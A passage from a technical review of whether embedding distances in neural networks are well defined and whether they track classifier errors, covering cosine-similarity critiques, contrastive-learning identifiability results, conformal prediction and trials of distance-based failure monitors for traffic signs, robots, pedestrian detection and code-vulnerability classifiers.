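Cain inserted such matrices into trained networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two embeddings shifted by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by all entries on either list) of 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight entries, so about one in six neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain reads it. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave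 nearly the same overlap. With a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the images.

These tests show which differences between embeddings the outputs permit. Cain chose the matrices, so the tests don't show that two real training runs differ in this way. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) restates a result that Roeder and colleagues published in 2021. If training reaches the exact optimum on unlimited data and the class vectors are varied enough, two runs of the same classifier give embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map, which the matrix A represents.

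The embedding can vary even more freely when the classifier has few classes. Class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so with 43 classes of road sign and an embedding of 128 numbers, at most 42 directions of the embedding can affect them. The encoder could add any shift along the other 86 directions, even a different one for each photograph, without changing a prediction, but Euclidean distance gives those directions the same weight as the rest.

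### Cosine similarity in matrix factorisation

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which can select one set of distances from the family. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) used a model simple enough to solve exactly to show how much the choice of penalty matters.

The model recommends items such as films. A matrix X records which users chose which items, and training approximates it by XABᵀ, where A and B are the model's two factors (A no longer denotes the inserted matrix). The rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings, so each prediction is the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. Practitioners often then compare two items by the cosine of their embeddings, a quantity that training never used.

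Steck and colleagues compare two objectives, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first depends only on the product ABᵀ, so multiplying a column of A by some number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number changes nothing. The second penalises each factor separately, which fixes the solution up to a rotation, and rotations don't affect cosines. For example, if two numbers must multiply to 4, a penalty on their squared product is always 16, but a penalty on the sum of their squares is 8 for 2 and 2, and 17 for 4 and 1.

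The first objective allows embeddings to be rescaled in ways that change the cosines between items but leave the predictions exactly the same. When the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one such scaling makes the cosine between every two different items zero, so that no item resembles any other. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using embeddings with 50 coordinates. Moderate rescalings of one trained model produced visibly different patterns of similarity between items.

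Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the first objective also predicted held-out data better. An engineer who chooses the more accurate model may therefore choose the one with arbitrary cosines. In neural networks, the first penalty corresponds roughly to dropout, which blanks out random inputs during training, and the second to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Many networks use both, so training settles on some scaling, but nobody selected it for the neighbours it produces. The proofs cover only linear models, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from the second objective reflect similarity in meaning.

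### How far the defenders of cosine disagree

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training. If every item embedding must have length one during training, rescaling a coordinate normally breaks that constraint, so the scale can no longer be chosen arbitrarily. Normalising after training doesn't undo the rescaling, because dividing a vector such as (4, 1) by its length keeps the angle that the stretch produced.

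The proof has a gap. For example, two items at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first and second coordinates by √1.5 and √0.5 respectively keeps both items at length one but changes their cosine to 0.5. Applying the inverse scaling to the user embeddings keeps the predictions unchanged. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become √1.5.

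The claim therefore holds only with enough items in sufficiently varied directions. In 128 dimensions, ruling out every rescaling of the coordinates requires at least 128 items, and ruling out every linear map except rotations and reflections requires at least 128 × 129/2 = 8,256. A set of 19,000 photographs can meet both conditions, though only barely if training has packed them into 43 tight clusters.

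Bouhsine disagrees with Steck and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Steck and colleagues write that the underlying reason for the problem is "not cosine similarity itself", and their first remedy is to train on cosine similarity. Bouhsine accepts their algebra and concedes that their warning applies to recommender systems trained on dot products, to deep networks that mix several kinds of regularisation, and to embeddings normalised only after training. They differ over Bouhsine's further claim that sentence encoders normalised during training give scores that "reflect genuine semantic relationships". The proof, once repaired, shows only that the cosines are unique, which is a weaker property.

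Cain recommends using either measures that stay the same under any invertible map or coordinates fixed by a stated rule. Some of the methods he discusses, such as canonical correlation analysis, compare two whole sets of embeddings, so they can't rank the neighbours of one road sign. Whitening can be used to rank them. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, which is equivalent to using the Mahalanobis distance. If the coordinates change, recomputing the whitening cancels the change up to a rotation.

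Bouhsine's constraint also fixes the coordinates by a rule, so the two proposals are compatible. Neither shows that its choice of distance is the right one. The variances in Cain's digit network ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one, whether the stretched direction carried information or noise.

### Text encoders with a few dominant directions

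Evidence from text encoders also suggests that a cosine-based loss is not sufficient. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters, on seven data sets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. For each encoder, Parupudi compared 19 similarity formulas by the rank correlation between their scores and the labels.

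The main measure of uneven spread was the share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate. That share was above 1% for nine encoders, which Parupudi calls crowded.

| | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation using cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Mean gain from the best other formula | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change for cosine after removing the ten main directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

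Across all 19 encoders, the share of variance in the top coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain and a rank correlation of 0.86. Without GPT-2, the extreme case, the linear correlation was 0.91. GPT-2 has 41% of its variance in one coordinate, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996, so cosine can barely distinguish them.

Removing the ten dominant directions from the crowded encoders eliminated 87% of the other formulas' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%, so the dominant directions seem to be responsible. Parupudi does not call this proof of a cause, because removing the directions also discards whatever else they contain. They evidently contained useful information in the well-spread encoders, where cosine performed slightly worse without them.

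The encoder E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective, but its embeddings are still crowded together, and other formulas outperform cosine on them. Multilingual BERT wasn't trained for cosine, yet its embeddings are well spread and cosine is hard to beat. Scaling every embedding to length one barely changed the results. Training for cosine may make the distances unique, as Bouhsine argues, but it doesn't ensure that they are the most useful.

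The formulas that beat cosine compare the order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences. Unlike cosine, they depend on the axes, so rotating the embeddings would change their scores but not a cosine-based loss. Their advantage may therefore be specific to these networks' axes. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports that another order-based measure consistently beat cosine across 11 embedding models. Parupudi didn't test that measure, but a related one based on rank correlation helped only on crowded encoders, so it would be worth checking how crowded the embeddings from Ai's models are.

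Even when cosine similarity ranks pairs reasonably well, the same value can indicate different degrees of similarity for different pairs. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine over BERT embeddings understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements. A single threshold would therefore be stricter for frequent words than for rare ones.

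### When contrastive training recovers distances

Metric learning computes its loss from the distances, so an arbitrary matrix A normally changes the loss. The triplet loss still allows a wide range of distances. In the earlier worked example, the loss is zero for any negative whose squared distance from the anchor is at least 0.6, so on the unit sphere the distance can be anywhere from 0.77 to 2.

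InfoNCE, a contrastive loss common in training without labels, has no such flat region. It compares the cosine s⁺ of a positive pair, often two altered copies of one photograph, with the cosines sᵢ⁻ between the first copy and other photographs:

L = −log[ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

The constant τ is called the temperature. With τ = 0.5, s⁺ = 0.9 and one negative at 0.1, the loss is 0.18. If the negative moves to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.06.

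Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that the exact minimum of this loss can fix every distance. They suppose that hidden quantities z, called latents, generate each observation as x = g(z). For photographs, these might include the object's position and the lighting. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the latents are spread evenly over a sphere;
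- the positive partner z̃ of a latent z follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so partners become less likely at the same rate in every direction;
- g never turns two different latents into the same observation;
- the encoder is smooth and flexible enough to match these probabilities, and training reaches the exact minimum with an unlimited number of negatives.

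With unlimited negatives, the loss is, apart from constants, a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one the encoder implies, which is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The encoder's density is proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), so for embeddings of length one and τ = 1/κ, equality requires f(x)·f(x̃) = z·z̃. Every cosine between embeddings then equals the cosine between the corresponding latents, so the embeddings match the latents up to a rotation or reflection.

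These distances are between latents, and they need not follow the labels. If the number on a speed-limit sign is a small part of the latent description and the lighting is a large part, a 50 sign and a 60 sign both photographed at noon will be close together.

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran tests on artificial data with ten latents, using linear regression to recover the latents from the embeddings. The regression explained 99.4% of the variance when the assumptions held and at least 98% in 11 settings that broke them. But a linearly stretched copy of the latents would score as well as a faithful one, because the regression undoes the stretch. The tests therefore support the claim that the latents can be recovered linearly, but the claim about distances still depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

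*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) identifies an assumption, the diversity condition, that ordinary training tends to break. It requires that positive pairs starting from almost any latent can reach every region that the data occupy. Pairs made by cropping or recolouring one photograph don't satisfy it because, for example, the number printed on a sign never changes within a pair.

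Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that if a latent z = (u, v) has a part u that stays constant within each pair and a part v that varies, some distorted embeddings have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one. The distortion multiplies v by a number slightly below 1 and rescales the result to length one. With a factor of 0.9, the distance between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which differ only in v, falls from 1.6 to 1.54. The distance between (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which differ only in u, rises from 1.2 to 1.28. The paper treats this as damage to the geometry, but a traffic-sign classifier might benefit, since distances due to lighting would shrink and distances due to the printed number would grow. The distortion does harm when the pairs vary something that a later decision needs, such as the colour of a warning light.

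In their simulations with three latent coordinates, a general-purpose encoder explained at least 99% of the variance when every coordinate varied within pairs. Holding one coordinate constant reduced this to between 5% and 25% for four of the five ways of generating data, and to 72% for the fifth. The earlier robustness tests are consistent with this result because they changed the shape of the distributions but still let every coordinate vary. Encoders designed to invert the generating process restored the figure to at least 88% in the four cases where such an encoder was available, but nobody knows the process that would have to be inverted for street photographs.

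Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and found that a new linear layer fitted to the embeddings was more accurate when the alterations used in training were more varied. They present this only as a check on the qualitative predictions. The experiment can't test distances, because a linear layer can compensate for any invertible matrix A.

Systems that match photographs with captions have a separate encoder for each, f and g, and score a pair by f(x)·g(y). Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, start from a proof that the contrastive loss is lowest exactly when the score is

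s(x, y) = τ log[ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + a(x)

The first term measures how much likelier the caption is with this photograph than in general. With τ = 1, a caption that is 50 times as likely contributes 3.9. The term a(x) can be any function of the photograph, because the loss only compares captions for the same photograph. Two photographs can therefore have equal scores with their captions even if one pair is a better match, which breaks the common-scale assumption. The optimum also fixes only the scores between photographs and captions. As in matrix factorisation, replacing f with Af and g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg keeps these scores the same but can change the distances between photographs. Requiring the embeddings to have unit length restricts the choice of both a(x) and A, but it also limits every score to between −1 and 1.

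Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs give the same embeddings up to a simple map. Structural identifiability means that the embeddings match the hidden quantities behind the data. An engineer can look for evidence of statistical identifiability by training the encoder twice and comparing the embeddings. Structural identifiability depends on conditions such as Zimmermann's assumption about positive pairs, which Nelson and colleagues say is impossible to validate without knowing the true hidden quantities.

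If two training runs differ only by a rotation, a rejection threshold still works after retraining, once the new encoder has embedded the reference set again. If they differ by a general linear map A, both the neighbours and the threshold can change. For intermediate layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that if the later layers distort local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two runs agree up to a rigid map, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times constants. The square root is 0.14 for 1% distortion and 0.46 for 10%, so the bound loosens quickly.

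### Inputs that training never sees

Giving the foreign sign the same embedding as the anchor did not change the triplet loss, because the loss depends only on inputs from the training distribution. All these results leave out unfamiliar inputs for the same reason. An encoder that minimises the loss would still minimise it if it gave every input outside the training distribution the embedding of one ordinary stop sign.

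The theorems do not guarantee distances for unfamiliar inputs. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that distances match for almost all latents, and Nelson and colleagues compare two runs while ignoring any set of inputs with zero probability. In Zimmermann and colleagues' main theorem, the latents cover the whole sphere, so no latent value is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar photograph must therefore be one that the generator g can't produce. The theorem covers only f(g(z)), so it doesn't determine where the encoder f places such a photograph.

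Training constrains the positions of rare inputs only slightly more. If the loss on one input can't exceed 5, and a certain kind of sign appears in one photograph in 100,000, then placing those photographs as badly as possible raises the average loss by at most 0.00005.

A continuous encoder places an unfamiliar photograph close to a training photograph that is almost identical to it, so a detector would accept the unfamiliar one. Guaranteeing that unfamiliar inputs are embedded far from the reference set requires the lower bound of a bi-Lipschitz condition, which prevents the encoder from placing very different inputs close together. That bound has to come from the encoder's design.

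## Trials of distance as a measure of confidence

Engineers can measure whether an encoder's distances track a classifier's mistakes, though no theorem guarantees that they will. The case for using distance as a measure of confidence is strongest when new inputs come from the same process as the training data. If a new photograph lands among hundreds of stored photographs of signs that read "60", the classifier has plenty of evidence for answering "60". If it lands in a sparse region or between two classes, the evidence is weaker and mistakes should be more common. Trials have often found this pattern, but its strength depends partly on whether the score uses the neighbours' labels or only their distances.

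### Early studies of distance and error

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) proposed one of the earlier confidence scores for neural networks in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. They find the k training examples nearest to a new input and weight each one by e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the input. The confidence score D is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples with the predicted label.

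For example, suppose a classifier predicts "60", and the three nearest examples are two 60 signs, at distances 0.5 and 1, and one 50 sign, at distance 1. Their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.37, so D = 0.98/1.35, or about 0.73. Adding 10 to every distance would multiply every weight by the same factor and leave D at 0.73. The score therefore measures how far the neighbours agree, with more weight on the closest, and is unaffected by their overall distance. An object far from all the training data can get the highest score if its neighbours share one label.

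Mandelbaum and Weinshall report that, on three collections of small photographs, D predicted mistakes better than the usual scores, which come from the network's output probabilities. They report that this advantage required training the network either with an extra loss on the distances between pairs of examples or on adversarial examples. They had not expected adversarial examples to help.

Three years later, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, tested plain distance without labels. They wanted to know when to trust a slaughterhouse automation system that predicts the pose of a cutting tool from point clouds, sets of points measured in three dimensions. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short vector and rebuilds it. For each new point cloud, they compared the distance between its vector and the nearest training vector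 with the error in the rebuilt version. Their plot shows the error rising with distance, and they suggest rejecting predictions when the distance exceeds a threshold and asking a person instead.

This is weak evidence for a confidence measure. Philipsen and Moeslund describe a clear trend but give no correlation coefficient, sample size or error rate. They also plot the autoencoder's error rather than the tool predictor's, so the trend might not hold for the predictor. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so their error is more likely to be linked to distance than a classifier's is.

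### Conformal prediction step by step

A score such as D ranks predictions, but it doesn't tell an engineer what error rate to expect at a given value. Conformal prediction, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos used to get sets of labels for traffic signs, can give any such score a known average error rate. The full procedure is:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n labelled examples, and train the encoder on other data.
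2. Choose a nonconformity score, such as the distance to the nearest stored example with the candidate label, divided by the distance to the nearest example with any other label. A photograph at 0.2 from the nearest 60 sign and 0.8 from the nearest other sign scores 0.25 for "60".
3. Compute the score of every calibration example for its true label.
4. For a new input, compute the score of each candidate label and convert it to a p-value, p = (c + 1)/(n + 1), where c is the number of calibration scores at least as large.
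5. Keep every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate ε. These labels form the prediction set.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, and 4 of them score at least as high as the new photograph does with the label "60". Then p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The label stays in the set if ε is 0.04 and is removed if ε is 0.05.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new input's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. In those cases p is 0.05 or less, so with ε = 0.05 the set omits the true label at most 5% of the time.

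The extra 1 in the formula counts the new input. Boursinos and Koutsoukos leave it out, which would give 4/99, or 0.04. The omission hardly matters with thousands of calibration examples, but it does when ε is smaller than 1/n. With 99 examples and ε = 0.001, the shorter formula drops the true label whenever that label's score exceeds all 99 calibration scores. That happens up to 1% of the time, ten times the intended rate.

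The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. If no scores are tied, the long-run error rate of a system calibrated once on 99 examples with ε = 0.05 typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 4,800 examples, the typical difference is about 0.3 points.

### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied conformal prediction to the inner layers of a network as well as its last one. Each layer turns the image into a new vector. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that when a network gives a wrong answer, some layer must have moved the image from the correct class towards the wrong one. The labels of the image's neighbours in earlier layers should then differ from the final answer.

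At each layer, the system finds the 75 training images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the input's. A candidate label's nonconformity score is the total number of neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. If a network has three layers, and 5, 2 and 0 of the neighbours have a label other than "60", the score for "60" is 7 out of a possible 225. The system predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value. If the p-values are 0.40 for "60", 0.03 for "50" and less for every other sign, the credibility is 0.40 and the confidence is 0.97, which means that "50" is unlikely but the photograph is somewhat unusual for a 60 sign.

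Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. They also presented inputs that the networks had not been trained to recognise and compared the average credibility with the network's own top probability:

| Network trained on | Test inputs | Average credibility | Average top probability |
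|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Photographs of objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel say in their introduction that credibility on such inputs is below 10%, but this is true only for the digit network. The two columns also have different scales. Credibility is a p-value, so by design a tenth of familiar inputs can have a value of 0.1 or less for their true label. Rejecting every house number with a credibility below 18% could therefore reject up to about 18% of ordinary ones. In Papernot and McDaniel's plots, credibility for ordinary house numbers is spread over the whole range, while the network's top probability is mostly above 0.8. A fair comparison of the two scores would measure how well each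 separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

High credibility was informative. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where the system disagreed with the recorded label at high credibility, and found images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9.

They also claimed some protection against adversarial examples. On traffic signs altered by three kinds of attack, the original network was right 3% to 12% of the time, and the layer-by-layer system was right 14% to 75% of the time. Those attacks targeted the original network, so a fairer test would use an attack designed against the neighbour search.

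### A robot, five speakers and 43 traffic signs

Boursinos and Koutsoukos used only one embedding per input, which makes the search faster. They compared two ways of training the encoder to produce useful distances. A siamese network has two copies of the encoder with the same weights and learns from pairs through the contrastive loss. A triplet network has three copies and learns through the triplet loss. They also tested the embedding from an ordinary classifier.

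The trials included two tasks besides traffic signs. In one, a wheeled robot with 24 ultrasound sensors followed the walls of a room, and the classifier had to choose among four movements from one set of sensor readings. The data held 5,456 sets of readings, and the encoder reduced each to 8 numbers. In the other, the classifier had to recognise which of five political leaders was speaking in a one-second clip with household noise added. The data held 7,501 clips, and the encoder reduced each to 32 numbers.

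Boursinos and Koutsoukos report how many prediction sets held several labels, rather than the average set size, because a set with several labels triggers an alarm. The table compares two of their designs at ε = 1%. One uses the siamese embedding and the distance to class centroids, and the other uses the ordinary embedding and the distance to single nearest neighbours.

| Task | Design | Sets without the true label | Sets with several labels | Time per input |
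|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Siamese, centroids | 0.2% | 45.8% | 0.06 ms |
| Robot | Ordinary, nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 35.7% | 1.6 ms |
| Speakers | Siamese, centroids | 1.5% | 14.8% | 0.1 ms |
| Speakers | Ordinary, nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 6.9% | 2.3 ms |
| Traffic signs | Siamese, centroids | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary, nearest neighbours | 1.0% | 0% | 24.4 ms |

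In these trials, distance worked most clearly on the traffic signs. With the ordinary embedding, every set had at most one label, and only 1% of sets omitted the true label. The ordinary embedding with nearest neighbours also gave fewer alarms than the siamese design on the other two tasks, but it took more than 20 times as long per input. With centroids, the ordinary embedding was about as fast as the siamese design but gave several labels for 68% to 78% of inputs. The robot results also depend on ε. When ε was 2%, the siamese design gave several labels for 13.4% of readings and the ordinary embedding for 27.8%.

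Boursinos and Koutsoukos timed both designs on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The average times on all three tasks were below the 33 milliseconds between frames of ordinary video, but a computer in a vehicle might be slower.

On the robot, a vote among 20 neighbours failed completely with both the siamese and the triplet embedding. It gave several labels for every reading at both the 1% and 2% significance levels, probably because tight clusters make votes unanimous even when they are wrong. If all 20 neighbours are wrong for more than 2% of the calibration readings, those readings get the highest possible score, so even a label with no votes has a p-value above 2% and stays in the set. The error rate was 0%, but a monitor that never ruled out any label would have the same error rate.

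Error rates were usually close to ε, but for speakers and traffic signs, all six triplet results at ε = 1% had error rates between 1.4% and 2.1%. The test sets were small, about 750 clips and 2,660 signs, so chance may explain part of the excess. Another possible cause is the held-out data, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe as used for calibration, validation or both. If they also used it to choose the encoder, its scores would be slightly lower than those of new inputs.

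An engineer can remove the alarms by raising ε. With the siamese centroids, the smallest ε at which no calibration example had several labels was 6.2% for the robot and 4.3% for speakers. At those values, no test input had several labels either, but the sets omitted the correct movement for 7.1% of the robot's readings.

### Robots that fail partway through a task

More recent trials compare distance with monitors trained to predict failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, a monitor scores the model's embedding of the next action and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs and averaged the results over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%,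 20% and 25%.

Their own monitor learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. The distance-based monitors also had access to examples of failure. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The first figure in each cell is for tasks used in training and the second is for new tasks.

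| Robot model and setting | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours, cosine | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 67.0% / 51.3% | 75.8% / 63.9% | 85.2% / 83.4% |
| π₀, simulation | 78.8% / 63.4% | 58.0% / 62.3% | 88.5% / 89.2% |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 63.7% / 61.1% | 53.5% / 70.4% | 85.6% / 71.3% |
| π₀.₅, real arm, cubes | 68.3% / 68.1% | 67.4% / 65.8% | 96.6% / 91.4% |
| π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen | 77.9% / 63.0% | 69.3% / 64.4% | 96.8% / 97.2% |

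Distance-based monitors did worse than the trained monitor in every comparison in this table, usually by a wide margin. The closest result was on new tasks with π₀.₅ in simulation, where nearest neighbours came within a percentage point of the trained monitor, a gap much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On one other measure, time-weighted accuracy, which penalises late alarms, the Mahalanobis monitor scored highest for π₀ on familiar tasks, at 71.5% compared with 69.3% for the trained monitor. The paper's text nevertheless describes the new method as best throughout.

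Choosing a distance measure in advance is also hard. On familiar simulated tasks, nearest neighbours scored 9 points higher than the Mahalanobis distance for OpenVLA but 21 points lower for π₀. The Mahalanobis monitor did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones in all five settings, and for OpenVLA its performance fell close to chance. A new task probably moves the embeddings away from the training data whether the robot succeeds or fails, so distance alone can't distinguish success from failure. However, nearest neighbours did better on new tasks than on familiar ones in two of the five settings.

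### People that a detector misses

A missed pedestrian is harder to detect by distance, because the image may look ordinary. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has overlooked a person. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. The distance monitor stored embeddings of safe images only and measured how far each new image lay from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

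On 2,693 ordinary photographs, distance barely separated unsafe images from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.543, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor, and 65.1% in the images that the distance monitor accepted when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector can miss people who are small, partly hidden or in a crowd, but such scenes are also common in the training photographs, so their embeddings may not be far from the reference set.

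Zimmermann and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and is trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929, and the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor also relies on a distance, the angle between two embeddings of the same image. However, training made that angle depend directly on the detector's failures, whereas the distance to stored images depends on how novel an image is.

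Distance was more useful on images in unfamiliar styles. Over six such collections, its AUROC averaged 0.689, compared with 0.803 for the trained monitor. In two of the six, it accepted images in which the detector found a larger share of the people:

| Images | No monitor | Distance to stored images | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
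| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar collections | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

None of the monitors made the detector safe on these images. Even among the images that the best monitor accepted, the detector missed about two people in three. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary photographs and unfamiliar styles, but its results give 34.2% for the unfamiliar styles.

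### Error rates by distance in software code

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) measured more directly how error changes with distance. They trained classifiers to decide whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw. Every flawed function in their data comes with its repaired version, and the two often differ in only a few characters. The test set had 845 pairs, or 1,690 functions. They sorted the functions by cosine distance to the nearest training example and divided them into ten equal groups.

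CodeBERT, a language model for program code, had an error rate of 16.6% in the nearest group and 52.1% in the farthest, where guessing would give 50%. They also report the accuracy of the nearest three groups together and of the farthest four. These figures and the overall accuracy of 61.4% are enough to work out the rates in between:

| Distance from the training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 16.6% |
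| Next two tenths | about 34% |
| Middle three tenths | about 38% |
| Next three tenths | about 45% |
| Farthest tenth | 52.1% |

The error rate rises steadily with distance from the training data, but the largest increase comes right after the nearest tenth of cases. Beyond that tenth, distance is much less useful for predicting whether a particular answer is wrong. A randomly chosen mistake was farther from the training data than a randomly chosen correct answer only 59.3% of the time. If an engineer accepted only the nearest three tenths of cases, 28.4% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

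Slightly more than half of the test functions came from sources chosen to differ from the training data, such as software projects absent from training or flaws disclosed in a later year. Distance partly separates these functions from the rest, so some of the trend reflects the difference between sources. The table therefore doesn't show how well distance predicts error on inputs like the training data.

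Distance also ranked the shifts in the wrong order. Flaws from the later year were farthest from the training data, at an average distance of 0.705, and CodeBERT classified 57.4% of those functions correctly. Functions from unfamiliar projects were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy on them was lower, at 51.7%. The same mismatch appeared between types of flaw. Flaws that use memory after it has been released had an average distance of 0.566 and an error rate of 45.8%. Missing null-pointer checks had a larger average distance, 0.659, but a lower error rate, 40.0%. The common-scale assumption fails here because a single threshold would treat the more error-prone type as the safer one.

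The flawed function and its repair in each pair have nearly the same text, so their embeddings tend to be close together and at similar distances from the training data. If the classifier gives both the same answer, one answer must be wrong, and distance offers little help in finding out which. Even on familiar sources, CodeBERT classified both functions correctly in only 39.5% of pairs.

The neighbours' labels helped to explain the false alarms. Ievtushenko and colleagues ranked repaired functions by how much closer they were to flawed training examples than to repaired ones. The classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the tenth that ranked lowest on this measure and 58.8% of the tenth that ranked highest.

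They also tested whether CodeBERT's distances predict the errors of a different and much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. Distance therefore carries some information that the model's average confidence doesn't. But distance ranked individual errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.556.

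### Single inputs and changed conditions

An error rate from a trial is an average over many inputs, like the conformal guarantee. Suppose stop signs make up 2% of all signs and ε is 5%. A system could omit the correct label for every stop sign and still meet the guarantee, as long as it did so for no more than 3% of the other signs. An engineer can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but every class then needs enough examples. With n calibration examples of a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so ruling out that label takes at least 19 examples at ε = 5% and 99 at ε = 1%.

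Separate calibration still gives only an average over all stop signs, clean and dirty. It can't give a figure for one faded sign behind a branch at dusk, because no calibration set contains many copies of that situation. A trial can't supply that figure either, because it shows only whether the answer for that sign was right or wrong.

Even the average error rate can exceed ε when conditions change. Suppose an engineer calibrates a system on 99 daytime photographs with ε = 5%. The system then drops any label whose score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score. If 30% of the correct labels exceed that score at night, the system omits the correct label from 30% of its night-time sets. It may give no warning, because a night photograph that lands close to the wrong class can produce a set with exactly one label. To discover the problem, the engineer needs labelled photographs taken at night,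 and would need others to check performance in snow.

Adversarial examples change the conditions more drastically, because an attacker can search for inputs that give a wrong label the highest p-value.

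## Attack experiments on nearest-neighbour systems

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors kept some of its accuracy on traffic-sign images altered to fool an ordinary network. Later attacks aimed at the neighbour search itself removed most of that apparent protection.

In most of these later experiments, the attacker knows the encoder's weights and the stored examples, a setting called white-box. Researchers cap either the change to any single pixel value (an L∞ limit) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (an L2 limit). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range.

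### Why neighbour search seemed hard to attack

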